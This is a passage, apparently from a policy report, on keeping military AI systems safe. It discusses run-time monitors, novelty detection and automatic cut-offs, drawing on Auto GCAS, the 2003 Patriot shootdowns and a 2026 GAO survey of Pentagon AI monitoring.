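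The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had taken over. It predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path leads into the ground, the system prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, the system takes control, flies the jet clear and hands control back.

ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as a worked example of run-time assurance. In the version for crewed aircraft, the unassured function is the pilot, who has a licence but may still be disoriented or unconscious. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that most earlier systems on fighters only warned the pilot. They argued that any further large fall in accident rates would require a system that also takes control.

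The design works because engineers can calculate the last safe moment to begin the recovery. In a simplified example, a jet flying at 250 metres a second in a 30-degree dive loses 125 metres of height every second. Rolling upright takes 1.5 seconds, during which the jet loses about 190 metres. If it then pulls up at about 4 g, after allowing for gravity, its path follows a circle with a radius of 250² / 39 ≈ 1,600 metres, and it loses another 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 215 metres before it is level. The recovery must therefore begin about 400 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. The aircraft can measure its own speed, angle and height.

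According to Shapiro, the system has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would come to distrust a system that took the controls too early. Pilots can also override the system, according to the manufacturer's account, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

Shapiro reports that the Air Force's tests included 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, they would support a success rate of about 99.8% at 95% confidence. The system entered service in late 2014, and Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of the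 crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, which account for three-quarters of F-16 deaths. Both organisations helped to develop the system, so neither is an independent judge. But the US Navy will also begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Auto GCAS has also failed along with the aircraft it was protecting. In May 2023 an F-16 in South Korea partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), within half a minute the jet had lost its inertial navigation system and Auto GCAS, with no warning messages. Flying in cloud with misleading instruments, the pilot became disoriented. When the jet dropped below the cloud, he judged it too low and too steep to recover and ejected at 710 feet. A monitor that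 shares a power supply with the aircraft it monitors can fail just when people need it, so an assessor should ask what else fails at the same time.

### Why the balloon has no such boundary

An F-16 has a map of the ground before it takes off, but nobody can give the radar a list of the objects its classifier will misread. An input manager would accept the balloon because the balloon's speed, height and echo strength are all possible values.

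A novelty detector can still act as the safety monitor, but its builders can claim only that it makes accidents rarer, not that it keeps the system within a safe boundary. To compute coverage, engineers need a set of conditions in which they have shown that the monitor detects the danger. Testing with 61 balloons gives them only a detection rate for balloons of that sort, and the detector could still miss the next one.

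Monitoring the consequence instead of the input can sometimes avoid the problem. The display is dangerous because it can hide an object in a helicopter's path. A simple program could show every track that might come close to a helicopter within the next 60 seconds, however the classifier labels it. The program would need only positions and speeds, which the radar already measures, and it would work for kites and parachutes as well as balloons. It would add some clutter to the display around helicopters, and it would fail if the radar had not located the helicopter or never formed a track for the balloon.

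Calculating the hazard directly does not work for the gun, because a balloon and a slow drone can have the same position and speed, yet the commander wants to shoot down only one of them. Limits on time and area reduce the number of mistakes, but within those limits the gun still depends on the label. Before accepting a novelty detector as the main safeguard, an assessor should therefore ask whether the programme could calculate the hazard directly.

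### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence missile batteries misidentified and shot down an American and a British fighter in separate incidents, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News. A Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, investigated the Patriot shootdowns. Its full report is classified, but SpaceNews describes the public summary. The task force found that the Patriots had too much autonomy, which probably contributed to the shootdowns, and that operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. It also found that the systems for telling friend from enemy performed poorly, and that the military could not combine data from the Patriot radar and other battlefield sensors. Arms Control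 Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as saying that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise". The task force was puzzled that nobody had ever found the resolve and support for a robust fix.

A separate British inquiry into the loss of the British jet, a Tornado, found that the Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It also found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

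The crew could have held their fire, so in a narrow sense they were able to disengage. But the system gave them a reason to shoot and no sign that it might be wrong, and they had little time to look for one. A better switch would not have helped. A novelty detector probably wouldn't have either, because allied fighters were familiar objects. Data from another sensor would have been more useful, because it could have contradicted the Patriot's label.

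The F-16 became safer when a computer could take control from the pilot, while the Defense Science Board wanted people to have more control over a machine. These lessons are compatible because control should go to the person or machine with better information in the time available. In the dive, the computer has data on the height and terrain, while the pilot may be unconscious. In Iraq, the machine was poor at identifying aircraft, and people elsewhere on the battlefield might have had better information. Giving the crew a greater role would have helped only if that information had reached them in time.

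### The case for automatic cut-offs

The Defense Innovation Board argued in 2019 that commanders need "off-ramps", usually political or diplomatic steps that ease a confrontation. These steps take time, and AI systems reacting to an adversary's systems might leave no time for them. The Board drew on the stock market, where the Securities and Exchange Commission introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices reach preset thresholds. The Board suggested three military equivalents: limiting the type or amount of force a system may use, separating AI cyber systems from one another, and requiring several layers of authorisation.

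Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* describes the Board's public debate on the off switch. The question seemed to be whether weapons would have to be slow enough for people to intervene, which would often defeat their purpose. The Board settled on "human or automated" disengagement, but the department later dropped those words.

The Board's chairman, Eric Schmidt, nevertheless told reporters that giving up human control would cross a line, according to Federal News Network. An automatic cut-off would not cross that line if it could only stop the gun and only a person could restart it, because the machine would not gain any power to use force.

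Suppose the gun may fire at no more than six objects in ten minutes unless the operator authorises more. If balloons drift over the base, the gun wastes fire on at most six of them in that time. The limit requires no novelty detection because it only counts engagements, just as a market circuit breaker responds to a fall in price regardless of the cause. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has published a more ambitious proposal, in which cut-offs would restrict AI-driven operations when the intensity of a conflict passes a preset threshold. That would be harder to build because there is no single agreed measure of a conflict's intensity comparable to a share price.

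The stock market comparison also fails because a trading halt stops both buyers and sellers, while a military cut-off stops only one side. An enemy who knew about the limit could send six cheap balloons and follow them with armed drones. If the gun did not fire at anything unfamiliar, the enemy could make its drones look unfamiliar. It could also try to provoke the rapid switching that ASTM warns about.

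Builders can reduce this risk in several ways:

- Hold fire only on the unfamiliar track, so that the gun can still engage the others.
- Send unfamiliar tracks to a second sensor, such as a camera, before deciding.
- Keep the thresholds secret and vary them.
- Let the operator release the gun with a single action.

Each of these has a drawback. A quick release, for example, makes it easier for a hurried operator to resume firing at balloons. But an enemy can also exploit a gun without a cut-off by launching balloons until the gun runs out of ammunition. Testers should try to provoke both failures before the programme chooses a limit.

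Cut-offs are harder to design for cyber operations. Milo Medin, the Defense Innovation Board member from Google, told Federal News Network that cyber systems may be linked in ways that make consequences hard to understand, and that their scope is harder to limit than in the physical world. Interruptions can also distort what learning systems learn, but the Board cited research showing that agents trained with rewards can learn to behave optimally even when operators interrupt them.

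### When off is not a safe state

A hypothetical classifier helps to warn of nuclear attack. Satellites detect sources of heat, and the classifier labels each one as a missile launch, a space launch, a fire or reflected sunlight. It then receives a pattern unlike anything in its training data. A missile might arrive within half an hour, and leaders could have only minutes to decide.

If the classifier wrongly reports a launch, it could push decision-makers towards starting a nuclear war. But switching it off would remove part of their warning if an attack is real. If there is no attack, they might mistake the loss of a warning system for a sign that one has begun.

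In a footnote, the Defense Innovation Board explained that the "harm" its principle was meant to avoid could include harm to the department's ability to conduct operations or make decisions. On that reading, deactivating the classifier could cause the harm the principle was meant to prevent. The adopted phrase, "unintended consequences", is broad enough to cover this too.

A better response is to disengage the classifier for that one judgement and keep the data on the screen. The heat source would be labelled "unclassified" and shown with the original measurements and any data from independent radars. Officers trained to read those measurements would then judge the source themselves. They might be slower than the classifier, and they could also be wrong, but they would know that the classifier could not identify the source reliably.

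The classifier should also have no power to act on its own label. The Board noted that two scholars associated with the Air Force had proposed an AI-based nuclear command system like Russia's "dead hand", which is meant to make retaliation possible after an attack has killed the country's leaders. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and General Shanahan said publicly that they personally thought such systems should not be deployed.

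The civil standard IEEE 7009 covers the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. To apply it, a programme must first decide what failing safely means for its system. A ground robot can usually stop where it is, but a warning system has no equivalent. ASTM allows for recovery functions that are "fail functional" as well as "fail safe". The warning classifier needs a fail-functional one, so that its essential job continues with less capability.

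Air defence has the same problem in a milder form. Fox News reports that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion. Switching off every battery after the first friendly aircraft was shot down would have protected pilots but exposed the troops and bases that the batteries were defending.

### What an ability to disengage must include

To be worth having, an ability to disengage needs a trigger, enough time, authority, a fallback and practice.

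The trigger should be something a person or program can observe, such as a novelty score above a stated threshold. "When the system misbehaves" would not work as a trigger, because the bird-hiding display looks normal even then.

The programme can check whether there is enough time to respond by adding up how long each step takes. In the earlier helicopter example, an alarm after 10 seconds left the operator and the crew just enough time to act. An alarm after one second would leave nine seconds to spare. If the operator has to telephone a commander for permission to override the filter, no time is left, so the operator needs standing authority to override it. The programme should also name the person who decides when the classifier is put back into use.

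The fallback needs its own test at the busiest time. A radar that handles 10,000 tracks a day averages about seven a minute. An operator who can sort ten a minute by hand could take over at that rate, but not during an attack that produces sixty a minute.

Practice is the cheapest of the five and probably the easiest to neglect. During an exercise, trainers can switch off the classifier or make it mislabel a track without warning, then time how long the crew takes to notice, act and restore normal service. An assessor should ask for those times, because a programme that has never run such a drill can only guess how fast people can disengage the system.

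## Checking whether systems in service are monitored

Programmes usually don't release their crews' drill times, so outsiders need other evidence that someone is monitoring a military AI system in service. The best public evidence is a survey of ten officials that GAO published on 14 October 2026 (GAO-27-107837). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment. The other seven said someone would, but some of them may have meant a kind of monitoring that would never detect the balloon.

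### What GAO asked and what officials answered

GAO asked ten of the department's components about one use of AI each. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Officials answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, and the case summaries reflect information up to March 2026.

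| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the system in operations | Six offices had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four officials said their system had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Oversight bodies | Nine components had set them up in guidance, or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven components had set them up in guidance, or begun to |

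The four offices that had not identified risks are probably a greater concern than the six that had. Any system that picks out targets carries risks, and an office that has identified them can start on remedies. The other four may have had a harmless use for AI or a project at an early stage, or they may not have looked for risks.

News accounts differ on the finding about requirements. KJZZ reports that four officials said their requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", which could mean that the requirements conflicted with the tenets. EconoTimes reports that no requirements matched the tenets, which sounds more like an omission. A radar contract that required only 95% accuracy on four classes would have such an omission, since it would allow monitoring without requiring it. Either way, the manufacturer would have no contractual reason to build a monitor.

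Two of the written responses are directly relevant to novelty detection. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, so teams working there must do without them or build their own. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics, which makes it harder to tell which inputs are unfamiliar.

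### How far ten answers go

GAO examined ten of the department's 378 known uses of AI and warned against generalising from them. Officials said the count of 378 was probably too low. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, three answers in ten would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share of about 7% to 65%, or roughly 25 to 250 of the 378 uses.

The survey also relies on what officials said about their own projects. An official who believes the contractor monitors the outputs will answer yes, even if the contractor does not.

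GAO's Alissa Czyz told the broadcaster that some of the projects were at an early stage. "Don't know" is less alarming for a prototype than for a radar that already guards a base, but it is still a poor answer because planning for a monitor is cheapest at the design stage.

Officials answered at least four months before the January 2026 strategy directed the department to move faster, so their answers can't be evidence that the strategy weakened monitoring.

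### Periodic and run-time monitoring

"Continuous monitoring" can mean checking a system's performance periodically for as long as it is in use, so a monthly review of its records could qualify. GAO used the phrase in roughly this way in 2022, when it wrote that deployed AI "needs to be continuously monitored" so that new data do not harm its performance, according to HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions*. GAO's accountability framework for federal agencies also treats continuous monitoring as a phase in a system's life, after design, development and deployment.

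*Periodic monitoring* examines many inputs or outputs together afterwards, whereas a runtime monitor checks each one as it arrives.

Suppose the radar takes one measurement of each of its 10,000 daily tracks, and the values for familiar objects follow a bell curve. A runtime monitor flags any track more than three standard deviations from the average. A separate program compares each day's average with the average in the training data. If the tracks are independent, the daily average varies by chance with a standard deviation 1/√10,000, or 0.01, times that of single tracks. The table gives all shifts in single-track standard deviations.

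| What happens | Runtime monitor | Daily average |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | About 27 false flags | Varies by about 0.01 |
| One balloon appears, seven standard deviations out | Flags the balloon at once | Moves by 0.0007, too little to notice |
| A change of season shifts every track by 0.5 | About 64 flags | Moves by 0.5, or 50 times its usual variation |

The daily average includes so many ordinary tracks that the balloon barely changes it. The change of season more than doubles the number of flags, but no single flag shows that conditions have changed across the whole sky, and an operator might attribute the extra flags to a bad day. A radar programme therefore has good reason to use both the runtime monitor and the daily average. Only the runtime monitor could help the helicopter crew, though, and only if the balloon stood out in whatever the monitor measured.

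The survey question, as EconoTimes reports it, was also about outputs, and even an instant check of every label would show nothing odd about "bird". Officials could have answered yes in good faith whether they had a monthly accuracy report, a live dashboard or a novelty detector.

### The offices that coordinate the work

The department is well behind on its plan for Responsible AI. In April 2026, nearly four years after Deputy Secretary Hicks signed the Pathway, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were still incomplete. The 35 finished efforts are little evidence that systems have monitors, since they include administrative steps. According to CDAO officials, one of the first efforts the components completed was to appoint or hire people to lead the work.

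The CDAO's Responsible AI Division has the task of speeding up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten positions for this work, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the CDAO had filled three. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured.

The Responsible AI Working Council, the department's standing forum for people who do this work, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reports that CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI and a contribution to government-wide resources on AI risk. Officials from four components said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. The Joint Staff, for example, had trouble coordinating work under the Pathway. The council has resumed its meetings but has no charter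 setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO considers it "at risk of lapsing again".

Individual systems may still have monitors. The Pathway leaves most of the implementation to the components, so an Army team could build a good novelty detector even while seven positions in the CDAO are vacant. Teams are more likely to miss out on learning from one another. If the Air Force discovers that a detector misses kites, the Army may have to discover the same flaw for itself. Six of the ten components said that sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the tenets.

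### Contracts and testers

A second review, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), covers how agencies buy AI. GAO examined 13 purchases in depth, four of them by the Department of Defense, and interviewed officials at five agencies. Officials at all five struggled to define requirements and decide how to test AI before and after awarding a contract. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement standards, said that well-defined universal tests for AI do not yet exist because the systems are so varied and complex.

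To save time, officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to get software to help communities plan for disasters. They then found that they could not require the supplier to test the software after the award. If the radar programme were in the same position, its office could ask for a retest after each update, but the manufacturer could refuse.

The White House budget office told agencies in April 2025 to use test data that the supplier cannot see and that resemble real operating data as closely as possible. Such data are good for measuring everyday accuracy. But if balloons are rare in operation, they will also be rare in the test, so the radar's testers would have to add unfamiliar objects on purpose.

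Monitoring also needs money every year. Officials on the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared infrastructure for AI, told GAO that buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the cost of supporting it later. For the radar, that support would include storing tracks, reviewing alarms and repeating tests.

The director of operational test and evaluation reports to Congress each year, and an assessor can look in those reports for an account of how a system coped with conditions its developers had not planned for. But in May 2025 Hegseth signed a memorandum cutting the director's office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The armed services run most operational trials themselves, so testing continues, but fewer people outside the service that wants a system now check the test plans and results.

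Outsiders cannot count how many fielded systems have a novelty detector. Unlike most federal agencies, the department does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, and the list of more than 200 AI activities that GAO consulted for the acquisitions review is classified. Commercial brochures advertise products with novelty detection, such as Sightline Intelligence's, but a sale does not prove that a unit has tested that function or even switched it on.

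### What an outside judge should ask to see

A written assurance that a system "is continuously monitored" is weak evidence that it is. An inspector, auditor or congressional investigator with the right clearance should ask for five records.

| Record | What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement | The kinds of unfamiliar object, the detection and false alarm rates, and the deadline for an alarm | It covers only accuracy on known classes |
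| The threshold record | The current setting, every change to it, and who approved each change | Someone changed it after a run of false alarms and nobody repeated the test |
| The alarm log, with the stored tracks | Alarms per day, what the operator did about each one, and how quickly | Weeks without an alarm |
| Results of disengagement drills | How long crews took to notice, act and restore service | Crews knew beforehand when the fault would come |
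| Retest reports | The model version, the objects used, and the misses for each kind | The version in service is newer than the version in the report |

The threshold record is easy to forget, but it may be the most informative of the five. If someone switched the radar's detector from its sensitive setting to its quiet one, the crew would immediately welcome the drop in alarms, but the alarm log would not show the additional objects the detector missed.

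A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% that checks 10,000 tracks a day should produce about 300 false flags a month. If its log for the month is empty, either the monitor was disconnected or somebody changed its threshold.

The judge can also test the records against each other by replaying the stored tracks from a randomly chosen day through the version of the detector that was in service, then comparing the alarms with the log. The judge can then add a few recordings of balloons and kites that the contractor has never had and count how many the detector flags. The replay can't show whether the operator would have responded.

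A programme that relies on an attentive operator has no threshold to record, so checks have to depend more on the drills, which should include unfamiliar tracks as well as faults in the classifier.

### What has to stay secret

The public will not see most of these records, partly for good security reasons. An enemy who knew the threshold could design drones that stay just inside it, and one who had the list of missed objects would know what to launch. Even a statement that a particular radar has no novelty detector would help an attacker.

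Classification does not prevent people with clearance from checking whether systems are monitored. GAO's staff consulted the classified list of AI activities and then published findings that revealed little about its contents. When a supplier's commercial secrecy keeps the Air Force from seeing inside a model, the remedy is to negotiate access before signing the contract.

Totals would be safer to publish than details of individual systems. The department could state how many of its AI uses have a runtime monitor that raises an alarm, how many have only periodic checks, and how many of the monitors an independent tester has tried on unfamiliar inputs. GAO could get the same figures in its next survey by splitting its question about continuous monitoring into those three parts.

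### The department's answer, and the argument about speed

GAO recommended that the department give the working council a charter and deal with the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email. Neither recommendation would require any programme to install a monitor, though a chartered council and a fully staffed division might help programmes that wanted one.

By 22 October the department had carried out neither recommendation, but only eight days had passed. Its response to older advice is a better guide to whether it will act. GAO had recommended a timeline for identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partly agreed, and in August 2024 it set a target of September 2026 for the next step but said it needed more money. As of September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the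 department to act on this and another earlier recommendation.

In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth complained of staffing and committee cycles that take months or years, and said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He was speaking in general terms, but his complaint presumably extends to a council that meets to discuss good practice.

GAO replies that responsible practice helps the department move fast, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* also reports. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". He argues that good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limits. This argument is persuasive for a monitor that works, but one with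 constant false alarms could slow adoption by giving people a reason to switch off the whole system.

Maven's history partly supports both sides. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that the department first funded the project without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. The department got a flagship system that commands now use, but the officials found that they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries without clear requirements in the contracts. Nearly a decade after the project began, they are adding metrics and performance requirements before they award the follow-on contracts.
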